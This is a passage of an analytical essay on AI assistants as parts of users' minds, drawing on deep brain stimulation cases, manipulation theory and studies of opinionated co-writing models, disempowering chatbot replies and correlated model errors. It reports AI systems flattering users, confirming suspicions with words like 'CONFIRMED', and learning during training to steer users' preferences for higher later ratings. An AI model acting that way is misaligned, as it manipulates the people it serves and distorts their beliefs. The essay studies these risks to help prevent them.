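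Their rule was to ask him in the state in which he could understand the options and compare them. Without stimulation he could think about both futures, whereas in the manic state he lacked insight into his own condition. That is a better reason for the rule than saying that the unstimulated man was the real one. Parkinson's disease itself can alter mood, motivation and judgment, as *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes* stresses, so even without stimulation he wasn't simply the man he had been before he fell ill.

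He may have chosen the manic state simply because he preferred getting up in the morning to lying in bed. His choice doesn't show that he thought this state was truer to himself. The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer raised that possibility, but *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* objects that it rests on her interpretation of the case and not on his testimony.

Suppose instead that a patient rejects a setting whenever the current is low and asks for it whenever the current is high. If doctors went by the second answer, they would have to accept any stimulator that made its user happy enough. Christiano's definition of alignment has the same problem, because it doesn't specify which of the user's wants count. The Dutch doctors decided which answer to follow by returning the patient to a state in which the device had less influence on the answer.

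The rule leaves two difficulties. The first is that the Dutch patient was competent when he chose a condition in which he could no longer reconsider. Ulysses told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his orders only until the ship had passed the Sirens, but the patient's arrangement had no natural end. Doctors could lower the current at intervals and ask him whether he still wanted it, which would be a removal test for wishes instead of skills. Each test would confine him to bed for a while, and he might find it distressing to learn what he had been doing.

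The other is that a person who can't make a valid decision can still suffer. If he had been terrified on the ward, his earlier consent would not have been enough reason to continue. Doctors can refuse to let the manic man choose his settings and still treat his distress as evidence about whether his earlier choice is working out.

Other reports describe stimulation that affected impulses. *A manic episode after bilateral subthalamic stimulation in a patient with advanced Parkinson's disease* (Claeys, Santens and colleagues, 2013) reports another case of mania. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* retells the case of a 64-year-old man who, two days after surgery, attacked hospital staff and his family and tried to steal electric wires and bath towels. His aggression varied with the strength of the current, and a moderate dose of an antipsychotic controlled it.

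That paper discusses such cases using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's example of an unwilling addict, who craves a drug but wishes he did not. The example fits a device that produces an urge without changing what its user thinks of the urge, as with the smoker's craving. It fits the Dutch case badly, because mania also took away the insight that might have led the man to object. A check that relies on users disowning unwanted influences would miss cases like his.

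### What patients say about themselves

In *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life*, a few patients and family caregivers said the patient had become impulsive, irritable, euphoric, selfish or withdrawn after treatment. One caregiver said a relative cried at films, which he had never done before. Some changes faded after a few months and others lasted. Some exaggerated traits that had already developed with the disease.

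People with psychiatric disorders may hope that treatment will change them. *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* reports that participants wanted their earlier selves back. It cites two researchers who argue that treatment has failed if the patient's personality stays the same. It also warns that people who have been depressed for decades should not expect to return to exactly who they were. *Becoming more oneself?*, which draws on the experiences of 18 people with OCD, notes that personality change is hard to define in patients whose illness has affected their personality.

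Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of personality. *Clarifying the Normative Significance of 'Personality Changes' Following Deep Brain Stimulation* contrasts one account on which personality is a set of lasting dispositions with another that includes how the body moves and senses. On the broader account, a patient whose tremor stops has arguably changed personality. In a later review, Leentjens and colleagues ask a more useful question, whether patients experience a change as disruptive or liberating. People also revise their sense of who they are after a divorce or a bereavement, and this isn't wrong in itself. But the answer has to come from someone with insight into their own condition, because a manic patient may feel liberated.

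The ethicist Frederic Gilbert and his colleagues argued that the discussion had gone further than the evidence supported. They reviewed more than 1,500 articles and found a growing number of theoretical papers about changes in personality, identity and autonomy, but very few first-hand studies to support them. They called this a bubble. They also worried that a patient who reads that stimulation changes people's personalities might refuse an operation that would help. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, agreed that claims should be calibrated to the evidence but thought philosophy could still help work out what the evidence means.

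Gilbert and colleagues are right that case reports and small interview studies can't show how often stimulation changes people. Interviews after surgery can't easily show what caused a change either, because the disease may have progressed, doctors often reduce the patient's medication, and someone who can move again may take up activities that strain a marriage. But in the Dutch case, adjusting the current restored the man's judgment. That is good evidence, of a kind most interviews lack, that stimulation caused his mania.

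### Losing an implant

A user can also lose a device that has changed their life. Gilbert, Marcello Ienca and Mark Cook later described Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy who took part in a trial run by the company NeuroVista. Electrodes recorded her brain activity, and a hand-held unit warned her when a seizure was likely so that she could take medicine in time. The implant did not stimulate her brain, yet she came to regard it as part of herself. When the company ran out of money, she tried to keep the implant, but surgeons removed it, and she grieved for it.

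Her feeling doesn't settle whether the implant was part of her mind. The extended mind thesis concerns what a device does in someone's thinking, and people also grieve for things that aren't part of their minds, such as a house. But she lost more than an object, because she had come to plan her days around its warnings. An evaluator who looked only at her unaided abilities might have found them unchanged and concluded that the removal did no harm.

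Second Sight, an American company, made the Argus II, a retinal implant that gave blind people limited sight by sending signals from a camera on their glasses to electrodes in the eye. The company stopped making it in 2019 and nearly went bankrupt in 2020. IEEE Spectrum reported in 2022 that users could no longer rely on the company for repairs or replacement parts. A user whose external equipment broke might be left with electrodes that did nothing.

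A maker therefore needs to promise ongoing support before a device is implanted. In their later review, Leentjens and colleagues treat continuity of care as a matter of justice, since patients with stimulators often depend on very few treatment centres. Participants in ADAPT-PD could choose adaptive stimulation after the trial, with visits every six months, and those who stopped using it still had continuous stimulation. Leggett had no comparable fallback. Withdrawing an AI model can leave far more people in a position similar to hers.

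### Safeguards in use

Patients need the capacity to consent before they receive a brain stimulator. Mandarelli, Moretti and colleagues (2018), in *Informed Consent Decision-Making in Deep Brain Stimulation*, point out that many of the disorders doctors treat with deep brain stimulation can impair memory, attention and planning even before surgery. Leentjens and colleagues, in the 2017 review, want doctors to check again that the patient understands and agrees whenever complications lead them to change the treatment.

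Consent also explains why stimulation for OCD need not count as manipulation. The current changes what a patient wants without giving her reasons to weigh, which seems manipulative, but she could weigh the treatment before accepting it, including which thoughts it was meant to change. This justification doesn't cover a side effect that neither she nor her doctor foresaw, so the consent has to specify what the stimulation is meant to change.

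Patients also have some control afterwards. In ADAPT-PD they could pause the adaptive mode at any time and return to their old settings. But someone can stop taking a drug at once or disregard a therapist's advice, whereas a patient with a stimulator largely depends on a doctor to set it. Being able to pause the mode is also least useful against the effect seen in the Dutch case, because a man who feels marvellous has no reason to do so.

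Follow-up covers part of that gap. In ADAPT-PD, patients who stayed on adaptive stimulation had four scheduled visits over about ten months. Their devices stored up to 60 days of records, so clinicians could see how the signal and the current varied at home. Clinicians need to check the thresholds regularly anyway, because beta activity changes with medication and as the disease progresses. Relatives can notice debts or irritability sooner than clinicians can.

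The limits on the current protect patients between visits. Whatever the recording shows, the device can't exceed the strongest setting the clinician found safe. It can't switch itself off either, because earlier versions that could reduce the current to zero sometimes let symptoms return. But the limits guard only against effects the clinician saw while setting them, so a patient's judgment could still change over several weeks while the current stays within them.

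### Where the comparison with a language model breaks down

Each of these safeguards has a rough equivalent for an AI assistant, but the equivalents are weaker.

| Safeguard for a stimulator | Nearest equivalent for an assistant | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Consent while competent | Instructions the user writes while well, such as "don't encourage big decisions when I haven't slept" | The assistant has to recognise when they apply |
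| A pause that restores the old settings | A plain mode without memory or advice | The user keeps beliefs she formed in the full mode |
| Scheduled visits | Regular conversations with someone who knows her | Most users have nobody with this job |
| Limits on the current | Limits on subjects or on hours of use | No single quantity measures influence |

Ben, who believed that his coil could send signals faster than light, could have given his assistant an instruction of this kind while he was well, such as to send him to a colleague before he resigned over any discovery. Like the Dutch patient, he would have been deciding in advance, while competent, how others should treat him later. But doctors examined the Dutch patient, whereas the assistant would have had to judge Ben's state from what he typed, and it might have been wrong.

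An adaptive stimulator also has very few ways to reach its target, since it can only raise the current, lower it or leave it alone. A language model chooses among countless sentences, and the one that Williams and colleagues trained found ways to win approval that nobody had specified. Limiting a stimulator's single output makes it predictable, but an assistant allowed to say only a few things would not be much use for thinking.

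A user can examine an assistant's influence more easily than a stimulator's. A stimulator's current acts on her brain without giving her anything to consider. An assistant makes its suggestions in words, so she can ask what supports them, look up the source or reject them. This helps only if she examines what she reads, and many people in the experiments with chatbots that gave wrong answers did not.

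The most important difference between a stimulator and an assistant is that an assistant's effects can outlast its use. When doctors changed the settings on the Dutch man's stimulator, his judgment returned, so they could ask him what he wanted in a state that the mania had not shaped. A belief or ambition that Ben formed over months of conversation stays with him when he closes the app, so an assistant's user may have no such state to return to.

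## Can an AI that helps form beliefs avoid manipulating them?

An assistant's influence can outlast its use, so an off switch isn't enough to protect users from manipulation. Its designer also can't promise to leave users' beliefs alone. Otto's notebook changes what he believes whenever he reads something he had forgotten, and an assistant that never changed anyone's mind would be little use for thinking. To avoid manipulation, designers have to know which ways of changing a mind are acceptable.

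### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. They contrast it with persuasion, which offers someone reasons or incentives to weigh, and with coercion, which leaves her only one acceptable option. A person with a gun to her head understands her choice and can explain it afterwards, whereas someone who feels manipulated doesn't fully understand why she acted as she did.

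Susser and colleagues illustrate the difference between temptation and manipulation with a man who loves martinis but ought not to drink. In one version, his friends parade martinis in front of him. He knows what they are doing, so if he drinks, he has given in to temptation and nobody has manipulated him. In the other, different friends want him to stay sober. They know he worries about his weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where he is likely to see them, without telling him why, and he stays sober. Susser and colleagues count this as manipulation, even though he agrees that he shouldn't drink and nobody has lied to him.

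The second version resembles an assistant that shows Joan only the notes that favour the hospital job. She could judge each note, as the man could judge each article, but neither could judge the selection, because he assumed the articles were the usual news and she would assume the notes were everything relevant she had written. Selection bypasses a user's judgment when she draws a conclusion from it that she would drop if she knew how the selection was made.

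The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that "hidden" is too hard to define. He asks whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues reply that people can guess roughly why the pictures are there, but that the influence would be hidden if the alcohol industry had secretly paid for them in order to turn smokers into drinkers. On this account, an influence is hidden if it violates an assumption people can usually rely on. Joan assumes that her assistant picks notes because they are relevant. If training has taught it to pick notes that please her, its influence is hidden, even though she can see every note it picks.

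Susser and colleagues add that manipulators usually exploit weaknesses in how people decide, and that manipulation is more worrying the more closely it targets one person. They judge several of Uber's methods by these criteria. They consider the company's maps of passenger demand manipulative because the maps mixed current figures with predictions, which misled drivers about where they would earn more. Uber also pressured drivers by offering them the next trip before the current one ended, but drivers could see what was happening, so this was not obviously manipulation.

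### Manipulation that nobody intended

Susser and colleagues count hidden influence as manipulation only if someone means to hide it. That excludes steering that training produces by accident, such as the encouragement that Williams and colleagues' model learned to give gullible users. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) focuses on these cases. It describes four components that a definition might include and identifies a difficulty with each.

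| Component | When it is present | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Changing the user would raise the system's reward in training | A system may never act on an incentive, or may manipulate without one by imitating manipulative text |
| Intent | The system behaves as if it had planned how the change would serve an objective | Researchers have no agreed way to measure this |
| Covertness | The user is unaware of how the system is trying to change her | Users may misunderstand the system, and asking them about an influence can suggest that there was one |
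| Harm | The user ends up worse off than she would otherwise have been | Someone has to judge which changes are bad and what would otherwise have happened |

Intent here doesn't imply that the system has a mind. One way to look for such intent would be to block the route by which a system influences people and see whether it takes another.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues don't settle on one definition, but they think covertness is probably necessary. They call an influence persuasion if the person knows about it and accepts it, and coercion if she knows about it but doesn't accept it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) is more cautious, treating covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but one that sometimes backfires. One gap is the user who knows about an influence and doesn't want it, but is affected by it anyway. She had other options, so coercion is the wrong word, but a definition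 that requires covertness wouldn't count the influence as manipulation.

Intent matters less in judging a device that helps someone think than in judging a person. A user whose belief has been altered has the same reason to want it corrected whether or not anyone meant to steer her. The incentives set by training matter more, because developers can change them before releasing the system.

### When the influence comes from part of the mind

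Covertness is hard to use as a test for manipulation when a device has transparency-in-use, meaning that people stop noticing it while they use it. Susser and colleagues compare digital platforms to eyeglasses, which people wear and forget, and conclude that such technology is "already, in a real sense, hidden". If an influence is covert whenever the user doesn't notice its source, then everything a smoothly working assistant does is covert. The same is true of Otto's notebook, so the test can't distinguish a genuine notebook from a forged one.

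Their own point about reliable assumptions suggests a better test, which is whether an influence defeats an assumption the user relies on. Someone who wears glasses knows that they sharpen what she sees, even when she isn't thinking about them. If the lenses also brightened the windows of shops that had paid the optician, she would notice neither effect, but only the brightening would defeat an assumption she relies on. An influence can therefore go unnoticed without being manipulative. Going unnoticed does remove a protection, though, because a salesman's manner reminds a customer that he is selling something, and a device its user has stopped noticing gives no such reminder.

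The extended mind thesis also makes incentives harder to analyse. Carroll, Chan and colleagues use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows connect a system's decisions, the things those decisions affect and the system's reward. If one arrow runs from a decision to the user's state of mind and another runs from there to the reward, the system has an incentive to change her state of mind. They concede that the diagrams assume clean boundaries between a person's preferences, her beliefs and the AI. If Joan's stored notes are among her beliefs, the assistant changes her beliefs directly when it shortens a note, before she has a chance to object. An evaluator would do better to draw the notes as a separate item in the diagram, whether or not they count as part of her mind.

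Judging whether the device has harmed its user's beliefs requires knowing what she would have believed without it, and nobody has a record of that. Comparing her with her earlier self isn't enough, because people change anyway, often for the better. Some researchers instead try to estimate people's "natural shifts", the changes they would have undergone without the system. For a system that recommends posts, Carroll, Chan and colleagues ask what "without" should mean. Users might see random posts, the newest posts, a competitor's choices, or no platform at all, and each alternative gives a different estimate of how much the system changed them.

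Comparing a user with and without a device is especially misleading when the device is an extension of their mind. Without his notebook, Otto has no belief about the museum's address, so by that standard even a correct entry counts as a large influence. Joan without her assistant is A[∅], a person deprived of something she normally thinks with. It makes more sense to compare her with a Joan whose assistant selected and worded things differently. Nobody can rerun her last five years with another assistant, but researchers can randomly assign similar people to different assistants and compare their beliefs afterwards. That would show how much an assistant changes people's beliefs on average, but not which of Joan's beliefs are due to hers.

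### Five weeks of briefings

Suppose Marta, a shop owner, asks her assistant each week for a briefing on the council's plan to close her street to cars. She rates each briefing between 0 and 1. She gives a neutral one 0.6, so five neutral briefings total 3.0.

The assistant could instead suggest in the first week that the council despises shopkeepers. Marta finds this unpleasant and rates it 0.4, but it leaves her angry, and from then on she rates similar briefings 0.9. The five ratings add up to 0.4 + 4 × 0.9 = 4.0. A system trained to maximise the total would make her angry, while one that maximised only the next rating would not, because 0.4 is less than 0.6.

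Over *H* weeks, steering scores 0.9*H* − 0.5 and neutrality scores 0.6*H*, so steering scores higher if the system looks at least two weeks ahead. At two weeks, the totals are 1.3 for steering and 1.2 for neutrality.

One remedy is to score every briefing by what Marta wanted at the start. By her first-week preferences, each angry briefing scores 0.4, for a total of 2.0, so steering her no longer produces a higher score.

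But suppose Marta is sure the closure would ruin her. In the first week the assistant shows her sales figures from a nearby street where shops gained customers after it closed to cars. She dislikes this briefing and rates it 0.4. Then she visits the street, asks the shopkeepers whether the figures are right, and changes her mind. She gives 0.9 to each of the next four briefings, which explain how a shop can prepare for the closure. The ratings are the same as before, and her original self would still have given all five briefings 0.4. So the remedy that kept the assistant from making her angry would also have kept it from showing her good evidence.

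| Who rates the briefings | Neutral briefings | Briefings that change her mind | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta as she is each week | 3.0 | 4.0 | Changes her mind |
| Marta as she is at the end, for all five | 3.0 | 4.5 | Changes her mind |
| Marta as she was at the start, for all five | 3.0 | 2.0 | Leaves it alone |
| Marta this week, counting only the next briefing | 0.6 | 0.4 | Leaves it alone |

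Each rule makes the same choice in both stories, so each is wrong in one of them. The stories differ in how Marta came to change her mind. She changed it in one because of sales figures she could check, and in the other because of anger, which gave her nothing to check. No way of adding up her ratings captures that difference.

### Which version of the user counts?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem in general form. Most alignment methods assume that a person's preferences stay fixed. In their model, a person's "cognitive state", which covers her beliefs and emotions as well as her preferences, can change over time and in response to the AI's actions.

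In the paper's example, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. He would value this at −100 at first, but at 100 once he is a conspiracy theorist. A system that adds up his reactions as they occur has a positive total from the third showing onwards, so it will convert him if it plans at least that far ahead. The paper also proves a more general result for a simple class of cases with two cognitive states, where the AI can move a person from the first state to the second but not back. If the second state yields more average reward per step than the AI could earn without moving the person there, a system that plans far enough ahead will move them.

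They point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the same influence seem welcome, as with Marta's sales figures. So the mathematics may not show which choice is right.

Scoring by a person's original wants has further problems. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the scoring starts, the system will keep him one, and if he drifts away from conspiracy theories, it will bring him back to them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Marta's assistant would do the same if its developer took her "original" wants from a survey in the third week, when she was already angry. Anyone who has thought with an assistant for years is in a similar position, because the assistant may already have influenced her earliest recorded wants.

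This kind of scoring still leaves some incentives to change the person. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. A system that followed his original ambition would encourage him to become a poet and keep him at it, however miserable he was.

Making the system short-sighted helps in Marta's case but not in every case. Suppose a flattering briefing earned 0.7 in the first week, after which she trusted the assistant less and gave every briefing 0.5. Flattery would earn 2.7 over five weeks, less than the 3.0 from neutral briefings, so only a short-sighted system would flatter her. Sensational headlines work this way, and YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid them. A developer may also not know how short-sighted a system is. Carroll, Chan and colleagues note that if a company repeatedly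 retrains a system and keeps whichever version raises its profits, long-term manipulation can emerge even though each version looks only one step ahead.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight ways of scoring, including the four in the table. All eight either reward some influence that people wouldn't want or are so cautious that the system often does nothing. The most cautious one allows a change only if every version of the person would be at least as well off as if the system had done nothing. That protects each version of Bob from the other, but if neutral briefings count as doing nothing, it would also stop the assistant from showing Marta the sales figures.

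### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Marta's story assumes that what an assistant writes can change what its user thinks. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested this. In the study, 1,506 people replied to a mock online discussion with at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an assistant running on GPT-3, a language model of that period, which suggested how to continue whenever they paused for three quarters of a second.

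The researchers had given the assistant hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good for society or that it is bad. They repeated these instructions just before the writer's latest sentence because the model otherwise tended to go along with whatever the writer had argued. Writers could accept a suggestion word by word, ask for another or ignore it.

Afterwards, 500 other people judged the opinions in the texts, and the writers answered a survey about their own views. Writers who had used the assistant moved towards its side, both in what they wrote and in what they later said they thought.

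The second effect, the change in the writers' own opinions, matters more for an AI that functions as part of its user's mind. Someone in a hurry may accept a sentence she doesn't believe, and that alone would be a failure of fidelity. But these writers also reported different opinions after they stopped using the assistant. Perhaps some of them took their own text as evidence of what they thought. They could see and weigh each suggestion, but they couldn't see that the suggestions were all designed to lean the same way.

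The design also shows how to get around the missing baseline. The group that wrote alone shows what people would have said without help, and comparing the two opposed assistants shows how much the slant matters. The comparison works for groups, on one question, over a few minutes. The researchers chose a strong slant to find out what was possible, and a topic on which few people have entrenched views. An ordinary assistant would probably have a weaker slant, but people would use it for years.

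More recent work has moved from writing to advice. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which AI agents with hidden incentives measurably changed users' beliefs in the short term during everyday advice conversations. This result doesn't show whether such changes last, which matters more for someone who uses an assistant every day.

### Distorted beliefs in real conversations

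Experiments show how an assistant can affect people, but not how often it does. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of such effects in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Both lead authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

The researchers call a person disempowered in a situation if her beliefs about it are false, her value judgments are not really hers, or her actions conflict with her values. Losing a skill doesn't count in itself, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has a satellite receiver is not disempowered by that. Because a transcript seldom shows what a user values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, such as an assistant confirming a delusion, and separately looked for signs that it had happened, such as regret. One Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations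 and another rated the rest, so that no person had to read them.

| What the rating found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted view | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Signs that the user was severely vulnerable | About 0.3% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
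| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, software development | Below 1% |

In a sample of 1.5 million, 0.048% is about 720 conversations, and 0.018% is about 270. The rates for actual harm are probably too low, because a user who regrets following advice may never return to say so. The ratings are also rough. The model came within one level of the human rating on a four-level scale in over 95% of checked cases, but many cases it rated moderate could still be mild. The researchers also analyzed each conversation separately, so they couldn't track how anyone's beliefs changed across conversations.

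The assistant seldom invented falsehoods. More often it agreed with users' existing suspicions, such as that colleagues or the police were watching them, and used words like "CONFIRMED". It also gave exact figures for things nobody could know. In other conversations it wrote complete romantic messages, which people sent and sometimes regretted, reportedly saying things like "it wasn't me".

Much of this would not be manipulation by the definitions above. The users asked what to say or whether they were right, and the assistant openly told them. Its influence on their actions was sometimes harmful but hardly covert. The word "CONFIRMED" is closer to manipulation, because it implies that the assistant has checked something. A user who trusts it is relying on a false assumption, even if nobody meant to mislead her. An assistant can therefore distort its user's beliefs while hiding only how little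 it knows, and an evaluator who looked only for concealed aims would miss this.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which the user had visibly adopted a false belief. Ratings fell well below average only when users had acted and come to regret it.

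The share of rated conversations with such potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but it is unclear whether the models, the users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed.

They also tested whether Anthropic's training would reinforce the pattern. They had a reward model choose among as many as 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Its choices were about as disempowering as answers picked at random, which is better than the raw thumbs-up figures suggest. But the test scored single replies, so it couldn't detect a strategy like the one in Marta's case, which brings results only later.

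### Disclosure and balance

One possible standard is disclosure. If manipulation is hidden influence, revealing the influence should end the manipulation. Susser and colleagues hold that once people become aware of an outside influence, they take it into account like any other consideration. That is partly a claim about psychology, and there is reason to doubt it, since the warning banner barely changed an agreeable chatbot's influence.

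A specific disclosure might work better than a general warning. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* examines an interface that reveals manipulation during the conversation, and judges it by whether users' beliefs shift less. This is the right measure, because lower trust doesn't protect a user whose beliefs shift just as far. It would help Marta to know that the assistant had left out the council's reply to the shopkeepers, while a warning that the assistant may be biased would tell her nothing about this particular briefing.

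Disclosure also requires somebody to know about the influence, and perhaps nobody at the company knows that training has taught an assistant to favour notes that please Joan. Each disclosure draws attention to the tool, so an assistant that announced every choice of words would lose its transparency-in-use.

Balanced presentation requires less of the user. It would have ruled out both of Jakesch and colleagues' assistants, and it would keep Marta's assistant from making her angry. Evaluators can test for it by having users with opposite opinions ask the same question, then checking whether each receives the strongest points on both sides. But balance can't mean giving each side equal space. A briefing that gave Ben's coil and established physics half a page each would mislead him, and the sales figures from the next street pointed in only one direction. Someone has to decide what the evidence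 supports, so the designer must again rely on shared standards of evidence, which are limited on personal questions. An assistant can also give balanced answers and still be slanted in which subjects it raises.

### Endorsement and limits on planning

Perhaps the user should decide which influences she accepts. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest asking people beforehand what they would prefer, such as how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and asking afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. Both methods have a weakness. Marta would have refused beforehand to let anyone convince her that the closure was a good idea, and once angry, she would approve of having become angry. The second problem does occur in practice, since most of the users who had adopted false beliefs expressed continued belief rather than regret. Doctors could turn down the Dutch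 patient's stimulator and ask him again, but there is no similar way to remove an influence on Marta before asking her.

Marta could instead endorse a method in advance without knowing where it will lead. Carroll, Chan and colleagues note that someone can meaningfully consent to influence, for example by asking a system to encourage her to learn more mathematics. Marta might ask her assistant to show her the best evidence against her opinion once a month, with its source, and never to guess at other people's motives. Those instructions allow the sales figures and rule out the remark about the council, whichever opinion she ends up with. This approach comes closest to capturing the difference between her two stories, because it depends on how she changes her mind.

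Marta's instructions would offer little protection if training rewarded the assistant for getting round them. The remaining standard limits what a system may optimise, so that it gains nothing by changing the user's future state of mind. A developer could have people who have never used the assistant rate each briefing, or reward the assistant only for its present answer and not for how pleased Marta is later. Some researchers go further and train a system as if its outputs had no effect on chosen parts of the user's state, such as her beliefs or moods. Training then gives the system no incentive to change those parts, but its outputs can still affect them, so an assistant could change Marta's beliefs by accident.

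Strict limits would also badly weaken systems meant to change people. A tutor that was not rewarded for a pupil's later understanding would have no incentive to teach a difficult idea this week that would help her next month. Developers could reward the tutor for the pupil's score on an independent test, which shows that she has learned something, rather than for her approval, which might show only that the tutor has won her over.

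Marta's case needs both the limit and the instructions. With the limit alone, the assistant would never make her angry to raise later ratings, but it would also never show her the sales figures, because they earn 0.4 in the week she reads them and a neutral briefing earns 0.6. Her monthly request gives it a reason to show them, provided that training rewards the assistant for carrying out such requests even when she dislikes the result. She should make the request when she first sets the assistant up, because after a few years the assistant may have changed how much disagreement she wants to hear.

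## What changes when one model is part of millions of minds?

Marta can give her assistant instructions, but the model behind it also writes for millions of other people. Otto wrote his notebook himself and was its only user, so if he copied down a wrong address, only he went to the wrong street. A model that gets the address wrong may send everyone who asks to the same wrong street.

A commercial assistant combines parts that many users share with parts that belong to one person.

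| Part of the assistant | Who shares it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers that training adjusted and that determine the model's answers | Everyone who uses the model | The provider |
| Provider's rules, such as hidden instructions and the software that decides which model answers | Most users of the product | The provider |
| Saved notes | Nobody | The user and the provider's software |
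| Standing instructions | Nobody | The user |
| Past conversations | Nobody | The user can delete them, but the software decides how much of them the model receives |

The personal parts reach the model as text, and the shared weights determine what the model does with that text. The personal parts preserve less than a user might expect. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* points out that memory features keep a description of the user, not the working conversation she built up with the assistant. When a long conversation reaches its limit, the software closes or summarises it, and she has to rebuild whatever is lost.

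*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White et al., 2026) reports that more than a billion people use language models each week. In 2025, 800 million people used ChatGPT each week. An update that changed one decision for one in a thousand of them would affect 800,000 people, and it could push them all in the same direction. A forger who wanted to affect as many people through their notebooks would have to alter each notebook separately.

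### A crowd that asks the same source

Suppose a town asks 101 people whether closing a street will reduce traffic. Each has a 60% chance of being right, and their errors are independent. On average about 61 will be right, and chance typically moves that number by about five. The majority is wrong only if fewer than 51 are right, which happens about 2% of the time. So the majority is right about 98% of the time, even though each person is right only 60% of the time.

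If all 101 ask the same AI and repeat its answer, the majority is right only when the AI is. The table assumes that the AI is also right 60% of the time.

| People who repeat the AI's answer | People who judge independently | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | 98% |
| 10 | 91 | 92% |
| 20 | 81 | 73% |
| 40 | 61 | 60% |
| 101 | 0 | 60% |

If just 20 of the 101 voters follow the AI, that is enough to cause most of the loss in the majority's accuracy. When the AI is wrong, 51 of the other 81 voters have to be right to outvote those 20, and on average only 49 are.

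Even with a better AI, everyone copying it beats an independent vote only if the AI is right more than 98% of the time. If it is right 90% of the time, each person's accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, so nobody has a personal reason to stop asking it, but the majority's accuracy falls from 98% to 90%.

A real crowd would do worse than the 98% figure even without AI, because neighbours read the same newspapers and fall for the same plausible mistakes.

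Using models from different companies would restore less independence than it seems to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a second set, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on errors more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies, so the problem may get worse as models improve. Some questions probably have one especially tempting wrong option that people would choose too, and the study had no human group for comparison.

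*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so when the majority was wrong, some model nearly always disagreed with it. A user who compared models could take disagreement as a reason to check, but she couldn't rely on the majority to be right.

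Someone who asks a second assistant to check the first learns less than she may think, because when both are wrong they will often give the same wrong answer, which looks like confirmation.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from three companies to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 means they rose and fell exactly together. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Part of the 0.77 arises because Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome. Under that measure, two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception.

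Spiro also looked for the models' influence on people, using 179 questions that were open on the forecasting site Metaculus before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The site's combined forecasts moved in the direction the models favoured, but no further than the general drift towards the truth would explain. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to the models' answers. Participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments, who followed most of a chatbot's wrong answers, are probably a better guide to ordinary users.

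Shared judgments can also harm people who never use the AI. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Twenty careful human recruiters would also agree that some applicants were weak, so a fair baseline lies between these figures.

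### More alike in writing and ideas

Unlike a street address, an essay or an idea for a toy has no correct version. To measure how similar essays or ideas are, researchers usually have software turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and then measure how far apart the lists are.

Abdulhai and colleagues used 86 essays for or against self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and then revised after comments from an expert. They gave the same drafts and comments to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The students made small changes that moved their essays in different directions, while models from all three companies made large changes that moved the essays in much the same direction, towards a kind of essay that none of the students had written.

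One student concluded that the drawbacks of self-driving cars still outweighed the benefits, so America was perhaps not ready for them. When researchers asked a model to correct only the grammar, it wrote that America is not ready "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages". This is a failure of fidelity, because the edit turned the student's doubt into a condition for going ahead. A student who saw only her own essay could not know that other students' essays had moved in the same direction.

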